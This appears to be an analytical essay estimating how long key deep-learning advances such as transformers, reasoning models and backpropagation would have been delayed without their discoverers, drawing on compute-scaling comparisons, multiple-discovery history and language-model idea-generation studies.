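R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, while o1 was closed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In May 2026 it found that the open models had trailed by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Its earlier figures were three months and about 7 points.

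Estimates of open models' lag depend a lot on the measure. The AI newsletter Interconnects puts it at three to seven months on Epoch's index since R1, but warns that such comparisons use simple set-ups rather than the software people actually use the models in. For cybersecurity skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

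Even Epoch's two averages, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, measure different things. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level, whereas the gap is the difference in score between the open model and the best closed model of the day. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from a different index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60.

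These figures are good evidence that a leading company cannot keep a capability to itself for long. Like the four months from o1 to R1, though, they do little to show that the discovery was inevitable, because the makers of open models can use the closed ones, read about them and perhaps train on their outputs. Two models can also get the same score with different methods. Whether a company releases its weights is a business decision that has little to do with who would have made a discovery first. If OpenAI had not existed, the next reasoning model might well have come from Google or Anthropic, both of which keep their best models closed.

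### How long would the field have waited without o1?

The training method was public and cheap to try, which suggests a fairly short delay. Guo and colleagues put the cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding the base model and earlier experiments. GPT-3's final training run had cost millions of dollars, so a company with a good base model could attempt a reasoning model with much less confidence of success than GPT-3 had required.

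Base models had also just become good enough for the recipe to work. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any reinforcement learning. If its chance of success were the same on every problem, 16 attempts would include at least one correct solution 93% of the time. For a model with a 1% chance, the figure is 15%, so on most problems all 16 attempts would fail, every advantage would be zero, and the computation would be wasted. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the actual contrast is less sharp. As base models improved, the recipe became practical for several companies at about the same time, much as faster GPUs made large image networks practical around 2010.

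On the other hand, nobody else released such a model in the seven months between the GRPO paper and o1-preview. The chance of a gap that long would have been only 6% if the typical wait were two and a half months, but 46% if it were nine months. Tülu 3 is a further reason for caution, because its developers had rewards that a program could check but used them for something more modest. A delay of three to eighteen months seems reasonable, most likely about nine.

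Without R1, the recipe would still have become public on the same day, because Moonshot published its own. But Moonshot did not release the weights of Kimi k1.5, and R1's open weights and detailed paper had a large effect on later research. Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, calls the model "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). The Qwen team released the weights of a reasoning model with comparable scores in March 2025, about six weeks after R1. The team could have read DeepSeek's paper by then, so the wait might have been longer without R1.

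## Could more computing power have replaced a missing idea?

The delays estimated so far are how long the field would have waited for somebody else to find the same idea. But the field could instead have trained its older networks with more computing power until they performed as well. The transformer is the best case for estimating how long that would have taken, because researchers have compared it with the recurrent networks it replaced.

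### Turning a gain into years

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared very different improvements using a single measure, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement. If a new method reaches a certain loss with one unit of compute and the old method needs 20, the gain is 20.

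Suppose that the compute behind the largest models grows r-fold each year. After t years it has grown by a factor of rᵗ, and the old method catches up when rᵗ equals the gain G, so

t = ln G / ln r

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) estimates that the transformer's gain at large scale is equivalent to having 10 to 50 times as much compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, pre-transformer networks would need 1.4 to 2.4 years to catch up. The 10-to-50 range comes from earlier literature, not from the tests Josephson's team ran on a model with about 165 million weights.

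Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a growth rate of 4.1 a year. They also cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, which comes to 1.6 years at that rate. (Reasoning models cost more to run, which the gain does not count.)

How long it would take for more computing power to replace an idea depends on both how much computation the idea saves and how fast computing power grows. For the 1980s network NETtalk, nudging each weight in turn would have taken about 6,000 times as much computation as backpropagation. If computing power grew fivefold a year, it would make up that difference in 5.4 years. Under Moore's law, with computing power doubling about every two years, it would take 25 years, and longer for larger networks.

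Some ideas have no finite gain, because the old method stops improving. In the ResNet paper, a 34-layer network without residual connections did worse than an 18-layer one, even after three times as much training, so extra depth and longer training could not replace those connections. The formula therefore works only if the old design keeps improving with scale. It also requires developers to keep buying more compute without the new idea.

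### Recurrent networks against transformers

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens, where a network has more preceding text to use. Kaplan and colleagues compared the models by number of weights, not by compute, so their results do not give a compute-equivalent gain.

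To compare the two designs by compute, Gundlach's team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They took the best loss at each level of compute, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the remainder. With C as compute, the remainder fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs, C^(−0.089) for a transformer similar to the 2017 version and C^(−0.093) for a modern one. The step from LSTM to transformer made the slope steeper, whereas most improvements in network design lower the loss without doing so, as Hestness and colleagues had found at Baidu.

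Because the slopes differ, the transformer's gain grows with scale. The last column of the table converts it into years at 4.1-fold growth.

| What the LSTM has to match | Times more compute it needs | Years |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| A loss of 4.4 | 29 | 2.4 |
| A transformer at 2017 levels of compute | about 77 | 3.1 |
| One at 2023 levels, with compute divided by OpenAI's rule | 352 | 4.2 |
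| One at 2023 levels, with compute divided by DeepMind's rule | about 1,300 | 5.1 |

The comparison in the last row is fairer than the one above it because the LSTM also gets the best split of compute between model size and data.

So the number of years the transformer saved depends on which year's models we consider. The ratio of the slopes, 0.089 to 0.067, is 1.33, so a year of progress with the 2017 design would take 16 months with LSTMs. The LSTMs would fall another four months behind every year, and a delay of three years for the models of 2017 would grow to five for those of 2023.

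The last three rows are extrapolations, and the last two are very long ones. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual 6ND formula, and the 2023 budget is roughly 65,000 times that. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by making the difference between them 25% larger or smaller. Their estimate of the gain from all improvements up to 2023, originally 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 4.4 to 7.4 in years.

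The set-up may have favoured either side. Passages of only 128 tokens left little room for the transformers' advantage on later tokens, which Kaplan's team had found, to show. But the LSTMs' training passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, and the team admits that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well. The LSTMs also had no attention, although researchers were routinely adding it to recurrent networks by 2017. A world without the transformer would still have had attention, so the real gap could have been smaller than the measured one.

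Another reason to expect a smaller gap is that removing one part from a finished system exaggerates the part's value. Gundlach's team reversed four changes made to the transformer since 2017. The effects of the individual changes implied a combined factor of 3.55, but the team measured only 1.33. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. If nobody had invented the transformer, engineers would have designed everything else around recurrent networks.

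Other improvements would also have helped the old networks catch up. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) looked at more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Adding that to the growth in compute would cut the time needed to catch up from 1.4–2.4 years to roughly 0.9–1.5. But that rate includes gains from the transformer itself, which the old networks wouldn't have had. In the later breakdown by Gundlach's team, the transformer and the better division of compute account for most of the progress, and everything else comes to a factor of about 2.6, or eight months of growth in compute.

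### Would the money have kept coming?

Compute cannot grow four- or fivefold a year unless companies spend more, because chips do not improve that fast. Under Moore's law alone, making up for a 77-fold gain would take more than 12 years instead of three. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, as saying that efficiency gains usually lead companies to spend more on training, because a more intelligent system is worth so much. If so, the transformer also raised compute's growth rate, and a calculation that removes the transformer but keeps that growth rate underestimates the delay.

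In 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether AI progress is smooth, and Ajeya Cotra and others joined in. Christiano thought that in a crowded field, a cheap new idea rarely achieves more than a large increase in compute. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised by an idea that helped even as much as quadrupling compute. Cotra illustrated his view with the first aeroplane. It was a leap in how high people could fly but not in the cost of travelling a mile, which was the sort of measure many people were trying to improve. Yudkowsky expected more leaps as large as the transformer, partly because he thought few people look hard for ideas that seem obvious afterwards.

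Christiano estimated the transformer's gain in translation at about 100-fold from English to German and 10-fold from English to French, and accepted that as evidence against his view. A reader who recalculated the gain from the 2017 results got results from no gain to more than 300-fold, depending on the systems compared. Such a wide range makes translation weak evidence for either side.

One commenter argued that without transformers, investment would have stalled. On this view, OpenAI would have spent about $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seen little improvement and stopped, because recurrent networks gain almost nothing beyond 100 million weights. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that nobody later produced a recurrent network that scaled well. Someone else replied that the outcome depends on what other research people would have done, which nobody can observe, and that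 LSTMs with attention were already popular.

The reply is right about the missing recurrent networks. Few people had a reason to keep improving recurrent networks once the transformer existed. It is harder to say whether LSTMs stop improving at 100 million weights. Gundlach's LSTMs showed no such limit, but the largest had only a fifth as many weights.

If the slope for recurrent networks did hold, ten times the compute would cut the part of their loss above the floor by 14%, compared with 19% for the 2017 transformer. The smaller improvement would not obviously have put off a company that already believed in scale, as OpenAI did. The practical difficulty was speed, because recurrent networks make poor use of GPUs and so take longer to perform the same number of operations. The compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so it leaves out this extra time. Spending on recurrent networks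 would therefore probably have kept growing, but more slowly than spending on transformers did.

### Would researchers have found a substitute?

Poor returns from LSTMs would have given researchers a strong reason to look for alternatives, and we now know that some existed. Like recurrent networks, RWKV (2023), Mamba (2023) and xLSTM (2024) summarise earlier text in a fixed-size memory, but much of their training can run in parallel. A comment in a discussion titled *Were RNNs all we needed?* quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who takes the many recent designs that roughly match transformers as proof that the design is not fundamentally important and that the data matter most.

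The success of these networks shows that other designs can do the job, but not that anybody would have found one by 2019 without the transformer as a guide. Their designers knew how well a transformer performs and could borrow its layers, residual connections and training methods. The six-year gap between the transformer and Mamba doesn't show how long the delay would have been either, because far more people would have been searching if they had not had transformers to use.

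More compute would also have made the transformer easier to discover. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* imagines that nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. A good transformer would then be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient, so anyone who tried it would notice. At a loss of 5.3, which takes much less compute to reach, a transformer is only 7.9 times as efficient, and poor settings could hide that gain. In the terms used for rival papers, the hazard rate rises with compute. Somebody would still have had to pay for the compute, but even slow growth would have helped.

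It also suggests that another group would have discovered the transformer before a giant LSTM could match it. The discovery would probably have taken about 18 months, or at most three years, whereas LSTMs would have needed three years to match the transformers of 2017 even with spending at full speed.

Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to the future in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Some critics say that language models will never reach human-level intelligence without a new paradigm, and conclude that such intelligence is far away. Alexander replies that the new paradigm may come soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. In its standard form, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

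a / (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

The formula's estimates are very uncertain because it uses only one number. Its 95% interval for the next transformer runs from about three months to 351 years, wider than the interval from a single pair of rival papers. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the formula suggests, because the field now has many more researchers and AI systems may soon contribute too. That is plausible, but even his figures imply a 75% chance of waiting more than three years. He is right that nobody should count on a long delay, but one is still quite possible.

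He also argues that companies have no reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling works. If scaling stopped working, he expects they would spend a few confused months testing proposals they already had, and then progress would return to its old pace. The history of deep learning partly supports this. The three flow matching papers appeared within weeks of one another when many people wanted faster image generators. But diffusion models were published five years before anyone made them work well, and Hinton's group took about three years to see what backpropagation could do. Companies today could test old proposals with far more compute and staff than those groups had, but his estimate of a few months holds only if one of the proposals works and somebody recognises it quickly. A year or two seems a safer guess if a good proposal already exists, and the wait could be much longer if none does.

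## Do researchers cut off from each other reach the same ideas?

Publication stops most rivals before they finish, which weakens every estimate of how long the field would have waited for another discoverer. When two groups of scientists cannot read each other's work, neither can stop the other by publishing, so historians can check whether both reached the same results. Isolation is therefore the nearest thing to rerunning history. Clancy looks at two long separations, during the First World War and the Cold War, to see whether they fit his estimates of how often people rediscover an idea.

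### Science during the First World War

The First World War split scientists into an Allied side, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central side around Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how complete the separation was, partly from the stamps Harvard's librarians put on journal issues when they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, 500 days in 1917 and 100 days in the early 1920s.

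They also studied the references in 35,126 papers from leading journals between 1905 and 1930. By their measure, citations to the other side's recent work fell by 85% after 1914, but this measure combines a fall in the other side's share of citations with a rise in the home country's share. Before the war, about 26% of the citations went to the countries that later became the other side. The results imply that this share then fell by about 12 percentage points while the home country's share rose by about 10, and the total of 22 points is 85% of 26. The other side's share itself roughly halved over the whole period, though it was down by about 70% at its lowest, around the end of the war. Citations to the other side's pre-war work did not fall, so scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than unwilling to cite it.

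The topics of papers also diverged. Iaria and colleagues compared titles using a method that recognises related words, so that a title with "manifold" counts as similar to one with "topology". For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from its own country and from the other side. After 1914, similarity to the other side's papers fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from the same country. Leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons work, hardly changed the result.

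The fall in similarity does not show that the two sides made different discoveries. A title gives a paper's topic, not its result, and most papers are minor. Both sides could have made the same ten major discoveries while their thousands of ordinary papers became less similar. Publication also leads other people to write follow-up papers, which raises similarity, and stops them from duplicating the result, which lowers it. Isolation removes both effects, so the fall in similarity shows only that the loss of follow-ups outweighed any increase in duplication. To find out whether the main results differed, somebody would have to list one side's major discoveries and search the other side's journals for each one.

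Even that search might find little, because the separation was short. If the mean delay for a discovery is five years, the chance that the other side makes it within 500 days, before the journal arrives, is 24%. Isolation also made scientists less productive. American biochemists, who had relied heavily on German research, published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to American biologists, who had relied on it less. Scientists without the latest results from abroad may miss discoveries that those results would have made easy, so isolation lowers the hazard rate it is used to measure.

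### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet mathematicians were isolated for much longer, to varying degrees from 1922 until about 1990. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that the authorities opened mathematicians' letters from abroad and required special permission to publish outside the country. In 1936 a political campaign accused the mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals. From then on, his colleagues published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals.

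By the 1980s Soviet and American mathematicians had very different specialities. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran attribute these differences mainly to history. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted Vladimir Arnold, and their fields stayed strong there for decades. John Milnor and Raoul Bott did the same for the study of manifolds in the United States, and Borjas and Doran write that Soviet mathematicians never replicated that research.

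Other differences came mostly from funding and politics. The Soviet state spent less on fields that needed equipment, such as computer science. A mathematician at Bell Labs told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union because it involved sensitive data. The shortage of Soviet papers on statistics is therefore weak evidence of whether Soviet mathematicians would have found the same results if they had been free to look for them.

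Some results certainly remained unknown on the other side. Clancy quotes the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When Soviet mathematicians began to visit, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy says that if his rates of rediscovery are right and the isolation was complete, most Soviet ideas would have been unknown in the United States. At a rediscovery rate of 2–3% a year, with results spread evenly over 70 years, 41–54% would still have been unknown at the end. He is unsure whether the real gap was that large, because the total number of mathematics papers and their citations changed little after the two sides came together.

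Researchers on both sides also reached some of the same results. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, showed that a fast method for one logic puzzle would give a fast method for a huge range of other problems, including timetabling and route planning. Leonid Levin reached essentially the same result in Moscow and published it in 1973. Both were working in the theory of computing, close to a field where Soviet and American output differed greatly. One case can't show how often this happened, but it does show that two groups can differ in the topics they study and still reach the same major result.

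### Neural networks in Kyiv and Japan

Neural networks had separate traditions as well. From 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Kyiv, trained networks with several layers, which Rosenblatt and Widrow had failed to do in the United States. Each of their units took two inputs and computed

y = a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂ + ex₁² + fx₂²

They chose the six numbers a to f so that the unit's output came as close as possible to the right answer for the whole network. Ten inputs give 45 possible pairs, and so 45 candidate units. They tested the candidates on data they had set aside, kept the best, and used their outputs as inputs to the next layer. They stopped adding layers when the error on the test data no longer fell. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

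This method did not need backpropagation, because every unit learned directly from the right answer and no error had to travel back through the network. The drawback was that an early unit could not adjust to what the later layers needed. Kyiv therefore arrived separately at deep networks that learn, but by a different route from the one that later succeeded. (Some Russian histories credit Alexander Galushkin, in Moscow, with a version of backpropagation in 1974, the year of Werbos's thesis. If they are right, that was one more independent discovery.)

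Ivakhnenko was not completely isolated, since he knew about Rosenblatt's networks and compared his own to them. His 1971 paper appeared in English in an American engineering journal, so censorship was no longer the obstacle, but few American neural network researchers were interested enough to take up the method.

Japanese work could also reach researchers in the United States. Amari published his proposal for gradient training in an American journal. In 1972 he described a network that stores patterns and can recall a whole pattern from part of it, and Hopfield published a closely related one in 1982. If Hopfield did not draw on Amari's paper, the idea would have arrived at most ten years later without Amari. Fukushima used the function that replaces negative totals with zero in 1969, 41 years before Nair and Hinton recommended it for deep networks.

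Fukushima took the convolutional layout of his 1980 network, the neocognitron, from studies of the cat's visual system by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the United States, and trained the network without backpropagation. LeCun did not discover the layout separately for the convolutional networks he trained in 1989. In a 2015 survey, he, Bengio and Hinton trace such networks back to the neocognitron. Adding backpropagation looks like a multiple discovery, because Wei Zhang and colleagues in Japan had done so in 1988, but by then both groups could read the 1986 paper on backpropagation.

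### Language models with a knowledge cut-off

A language model offers an artificial kind of isolation, because its training text ends at a certain date and should not include later papers. Researchers can ask it for ideas and check whether people published them after that date.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, did this to test novelty checks, programs that decide whether a proposed idea is already in the literature. They gave the abstracts of 30 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model with training data up to January 2026. It wrote 100 new ideas for each paper, or 3,000 in total. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, listed each idea's contributions and compared them with the eight most similar papers from before a cut-off in March 2026, and separately with the eight most similar from after it.

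An idea counted as "later-realized" if a later paper established at least one of its contributions and none of the earlier papers established any. Of the 3,000 ideas, 407 (nearly 14%) met this definition, and they came from 26 of the 30 starting papers.

Liu and colleagues had human annotators check 45 of these ideas. For each idea, one annotator read the 20 most similar earlier papers and judged whether any already did substantially the same thing. The annotators confirmed 28 ideas as new and rejected 17. The sample deliberately included doubtful cases, and after correcting for this, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the ideas were new. That would reduce the 14% to about 8%.

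The annotators did not check whether the later papers really contained the ideas. Some could see those papers for reference, but none were asked whether the match was right. If 60% of those matches were also right, about 5% of the ideas would count as later realized. Even a correct match may cover only one of several contributions, and the study did not measure whether the later papers were important.

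The results depend heavily on how loosely one defines a match. When Opus judged whole ideas instead of single contributions, it found that earlier papers had already done 101 of the 400 later-realized ideas used in the main tests. The seven existing novelty checks disagreed even more. Two rejected none of the 400 ideas as unoriginal, while another rejected 98.5%. Liu and colleagues' program, ClaimNov, rejected only 1.5%, but it accepted all 17 ideas that the annotators had judged already done.

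The choice of starting papers gave the model some help from hindsight. At least 50 papers published after the cut-off cited each one, so the experimenters knew its topic would be busy. In 2011, by contrast, deciding that ImageNet was worth a year's work was a large part of the achievement. The study also lacks a baseline for chance matches, such as how often ideas from one starting paper match the later literature on another.

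### Has the model already seen the answer?

Leakage is a serious problem for these experiments, because a model trained on a later paper can repeat its idea. *HindSight* (2026) compares a model's ideas with papers from the 30 months after June 2023, but the model's training data runs until December 2023, so it may include papers from the first fifth of the period the model is supposed to predict. The study wrongly presents these six months as a safety margin. To prevent leakage, the training data would have to end before June.

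*IdeaScientist* (2026) tested for leakage by giving five models the titles of ten later papers and asking what was in them. None recognised any. But if a model knew a quarter of the later papers, a random sample of ten would include none of those it knew 6% of the time, so the test cannot rule out a good deal of leakage. A model might also have absorbed an idea without being able to connect it to a title.

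*IdeaTaste* (2026) used a better test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model with data up to March 2026. It compared the model's ideas with papers from January to March, which the model might have seen, and separately with papers from April to August, which it could not have. If leakage were driving the results, the matches should have been closer for the earlier papers, but on a measure based on citations they were closer for the later ones. Papers by people showed the same pattern, which suggests that the two groups of papers differed and that the model had not simply copied.

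Liu and colleagues left about two months between the end of Sonnet's training data and the later papers. This is a sensible precaution, though some of those papers could have been online earlier as drafts or conference submissions. The short gap also means the model was predicting work only months ahead, after reading almost everything the human authors had read. Its successes suggest that some ideas follow readily from recent papers, as image captioning did in 2014, but they provide little evidence about ideas that took years.

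A more useful test for the history of deep learning would be to train a model only on old text, which none of these four studies did. Researchers could train one on text from before September 2014, ask it many times how to improve the translation of long sentences, and count how often it proposed attention. They would have to remove later edits from old web pages and avoid giving away the answer in the question. A judge who knows what Bahdanau did could easily see attention in a vague suggestion that the network should look back at the sentence, so the judge should count an answer only if it explains how the network computes the weights and how it learns them. Even a high count would not show how many years the discovery might have been delayed, because a hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred independent researchers.

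## If others were close behind, how much did the first person or paper matter?

Most of the estimated delays for deep learning's breakthroughs range from a few weeks to about three years. If a discovery stays in use for 50 years and somebody else would have made it three months later, the first finder contributed those three months, or 0.5% of its use. By this argument, the first finder matters very little when a rival is close behind.

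In 2023, Hinton said that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse AI, but he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). A commenter in *Geoff Hinton quits Google*, an online discussion, replied that Hinton is one of the few people who cannot say this. Somebody else would have got there eventually, but if Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had never worked on neural networks, the 2012 breakthrough would probably have come three to six years later. Somebody who worries about misuse might have valued that delay.

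### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth concluded from this argument that researchers who want to make a difference should learn from discoveries nobody else was close to making, and he asked an online forum for examples. His own tentative list was Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. Others disputed some of these. Several thought other physicists were close to special relativity in 1905, and that general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, was a better example.

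One participant objected that a singleton is hard to verify unless people neglected it for a long time, as with Mendel's laws. Otherwise, rivals may have been close and stopped when they read the paper. But a discovery has little effect while it is neglected, so the easiest singletons to verify tend to have mattered least.

Secrecy offers a way around this problem. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who discovered microorganisms in the 1670s, kept secret how he made his lenses. According to the participants, other lens makers took decades to match them, even though they knew from his reports what a good enough lens could show. This is much better evidence of a long delay than the absence of a rival paper.

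Shannon's case is harder to judge. Wentworth compares it with the transistor, which also came from Bell Labs. The transistor's inventors worried that a university group would beat them to a patent, but no such worry is known in Shannon's case. According to Wentworth, most engineers did not see a problem to solve, because they assumed that each kind of message needed its own kind of line. Shannon showed in 1948 that every noisy line has a single capacity, measured in bits, and that messages of any kind can get through with as few errors as one likes if they are sent at a rate below that capacity.

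His best-known formula did have rivals. For a signal of power P and noise of power N, the capacity in bits per sample is

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, name six other people who proposed similar formulas in 1948. Five of them counted how many signal levels a receiver can tell apart, which gives log₂(1 + A/Δ) for a signal with maximum amplitude A and noise with maximum amplitude Δ. Suppose a sender uses the four levels −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the noise is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The receiver can always tell the four levels apart, so each sample carries log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The signal's average power is 5 and the noise's is ⅓, a ratio of 15, so Shannon's formula also gives ½ log₂ 16, or 2 bits.

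The six were only partly independent of Shannon. Flandrin and Rioul's *Laplume, sous le masque* describes a 1947 symposium where Shannon and one of the six, André Clavier, spoke, with another, William Tuller, in the audience. Tuller wrote that he had finished his basic work by the time he heard of Shannon's in 1946. Jacques Laplume, a French engineer who published in April 1948, is the clearest independent case. According to I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology*, he was the only one outside the circle of people who knew each other or went to the same conferences.

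Without Shannon, the formula would have appeared in the same year, but nobody else is known to have developed the general theory independently. This explains why historians of the field can disagree sharply. Robert McEliece thought the time was not ripe for information theory, while Lars Lundheim called the formula a concept "whose time had come".

Wentworth's critics also asked him what practical work would have come at least five years later without Shannon. He pointed to efficient error-correcting codes, which Richard Hamming published in 1950. Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, designed a code that adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can repair any single error. One critic replied that engineers could have worked out such a code by hand once digital computers made it useful. The critic has a point, because Shannon's 1948 paper already includes Hamming's code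 as an example. Hamming therefore did not need to wait for the theory to be published, though he may have learned of it from Shannon in person.

### Would anyone have noticed the second paper?

A rival's paper replaces the first one only if people act on it. Of the six, the mathematician Norbert Wiener came closest to Shannon, using probability in much the same way. But he was not working on the problem of sending messages, and engineers found his notation hard to follow. Even Shannon needed help reaching them. Robert Gallager, a later information theorist whom Rioul and Magossi quote, thinks a much simpler paper by Shannon and two colleagues probably had more impact on communication practice at the time than Shannon's famous one.

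The hazard rate can account for papers that don't catch on. If rivals publish an idea at rate h and each paper has a chance q of catching on, papers that catch on appear at rate hq, and the mean wait for one is 1/(hq). If a rival paper appears every three months on average and one in eight catches on, the mean wait is two years. Backpropagation fits this pattern, since several people published it before it caught on.

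The objection is weaker when researchers are already looking for a solution, as they were when the three flow matching papers appeared. It also does not always favour whoever found the idea first. The 2012 ImageNet team, for example, mattered because it convincingly demonstrated a kind of network that others had invented.

### When do small delays add up?

Another participant in Wentworth's discussion imagined that science makes one important discovery a year and that each depends on the one before. Someone who made the 2025 discovery in 2024 would then bring every later discovery forward by a year too. On this view, even a short delay does harm, because it also delays every later discovery.

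This is true of a strict sequence, but many discoveries have several requirements that arrive separately. Suppose a system needs A, which arrives in January 2017, and B, which arrives in January 2018. If B does not depend on A, then A can be up to a year late without delaying the system. If B takes a year of work that can only begin once A exists, any delay in A delays the system by the same amount.

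| A is late by | Delay to the system if B does not need A | Delay if B builds on A |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | 18 months |

In general, a part that is d months late with s months of slack delays the system by d − s months, or not at all if d is less than s. Nobody knows d in advance. If it follows the constant-rate model with a mean of m months, the average delay to the system is

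m · e^(−s/m)

With 12 months of slack, a mean wait of 6 months for A delays the system by only 0.8 months on average, while a mean wait of 12 months delays it by 4.4 months.

A delay in one of the transformer's older parts would not necessarily have delayed the transformer. It used residual connections, from December 2015, and layer normalization, from July 2016. If residual connections had come six months later, they would still have preceded layer normalization. If they had come a year later, they would have been the last of the older parts to arrive, by about five months. Even that might not have delayed the transformer, because researchers may not have been trying to build it for some of the months after July 2016.

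One also can't simply add up the estimated delays. The central guesses for ResNet, the transformer and GPT-3 total three and a half years, but the field would have been delayed that long only if it had lost all three groups and each later group had to wait for the one before. Losing one group would have delayed the field by at most the estimate for that group.

A delay can also shrink over time, because computing keeps getting cheaper. One openly speculative essay describes an alternative history without DeepMind, OpenAI or the early advocates of AI safety. The ImageNet breakthrough still happens, but companies start buying GPUs in large numbers years later than they did. Transformers come out of work on translation, and cloud companies sell modest language models as dull office software. Then somebody notices that making models larger works. Using 2027 chips instead of 2024 ones, the companies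 largely catch up by 2027, but with few safeguards, because nobody has pressed for them.

The author says that none of this is evidence. Demand from AI companies funds much of the expansion in chip production, and in the imagined world that demand comes late. The story therefore relies on a convenient accident, in which the Dutch company ASML licenses its chip-making technology to others during the pandemic for unrelated reasons. Without that, catching up would have taken longer. Still, the story illustrates how removing a few organisations might change the way people build AI more than when it arrives.

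### Does the first version fix the path?

The first successful version of an idea may attract the chips, software and researchers that later versions would have needed. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery", in a paper titled *The Hardware Lottery*, for when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example of an idea held back for a long time by bad luck with the available hardware and software. Ordinary processors fetch data through a single channel, which makes them slow at multiplying the large tables of numbers that networks use. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules much better than networks. GPUs ended this disadvantage. Google's 2012 experiment on YouTube pictures used 16,000 processor cores,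 and a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four GPUs.

This shows that unsuitable hardware can hold an idea back, but it is poor evidence of lasting lock-in. Logical rules had a decades-long head start in tools and funding, and neural networks still displaced them, using chips designed for games. Several groups tried neural networks on GPUs from 2004 onwards, so even that step did not depend on one person.

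Hooker's present-day evidence is the capsule network, a design its inventors hoped would handle rotated objects better than a convolutional network does. In 2019 two engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which made capsule networks hard to study. This finding does not show that capsule networks would have won out on other hardware, and Hooker accepts that such counterfactuals are hard to model and that the data is limited.

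One way to test a suspected lock-in is to count the operations each design needs as well as the hours. If the losing design needs fewer operations than the winner but more hours, it probably lost because of the hardware. Recurrent networks make poor use of GPUs, but they also needed many more operations than transformers to reach the same loss. The transformer's fit with GPUs therefore added to an advantage that was already large.

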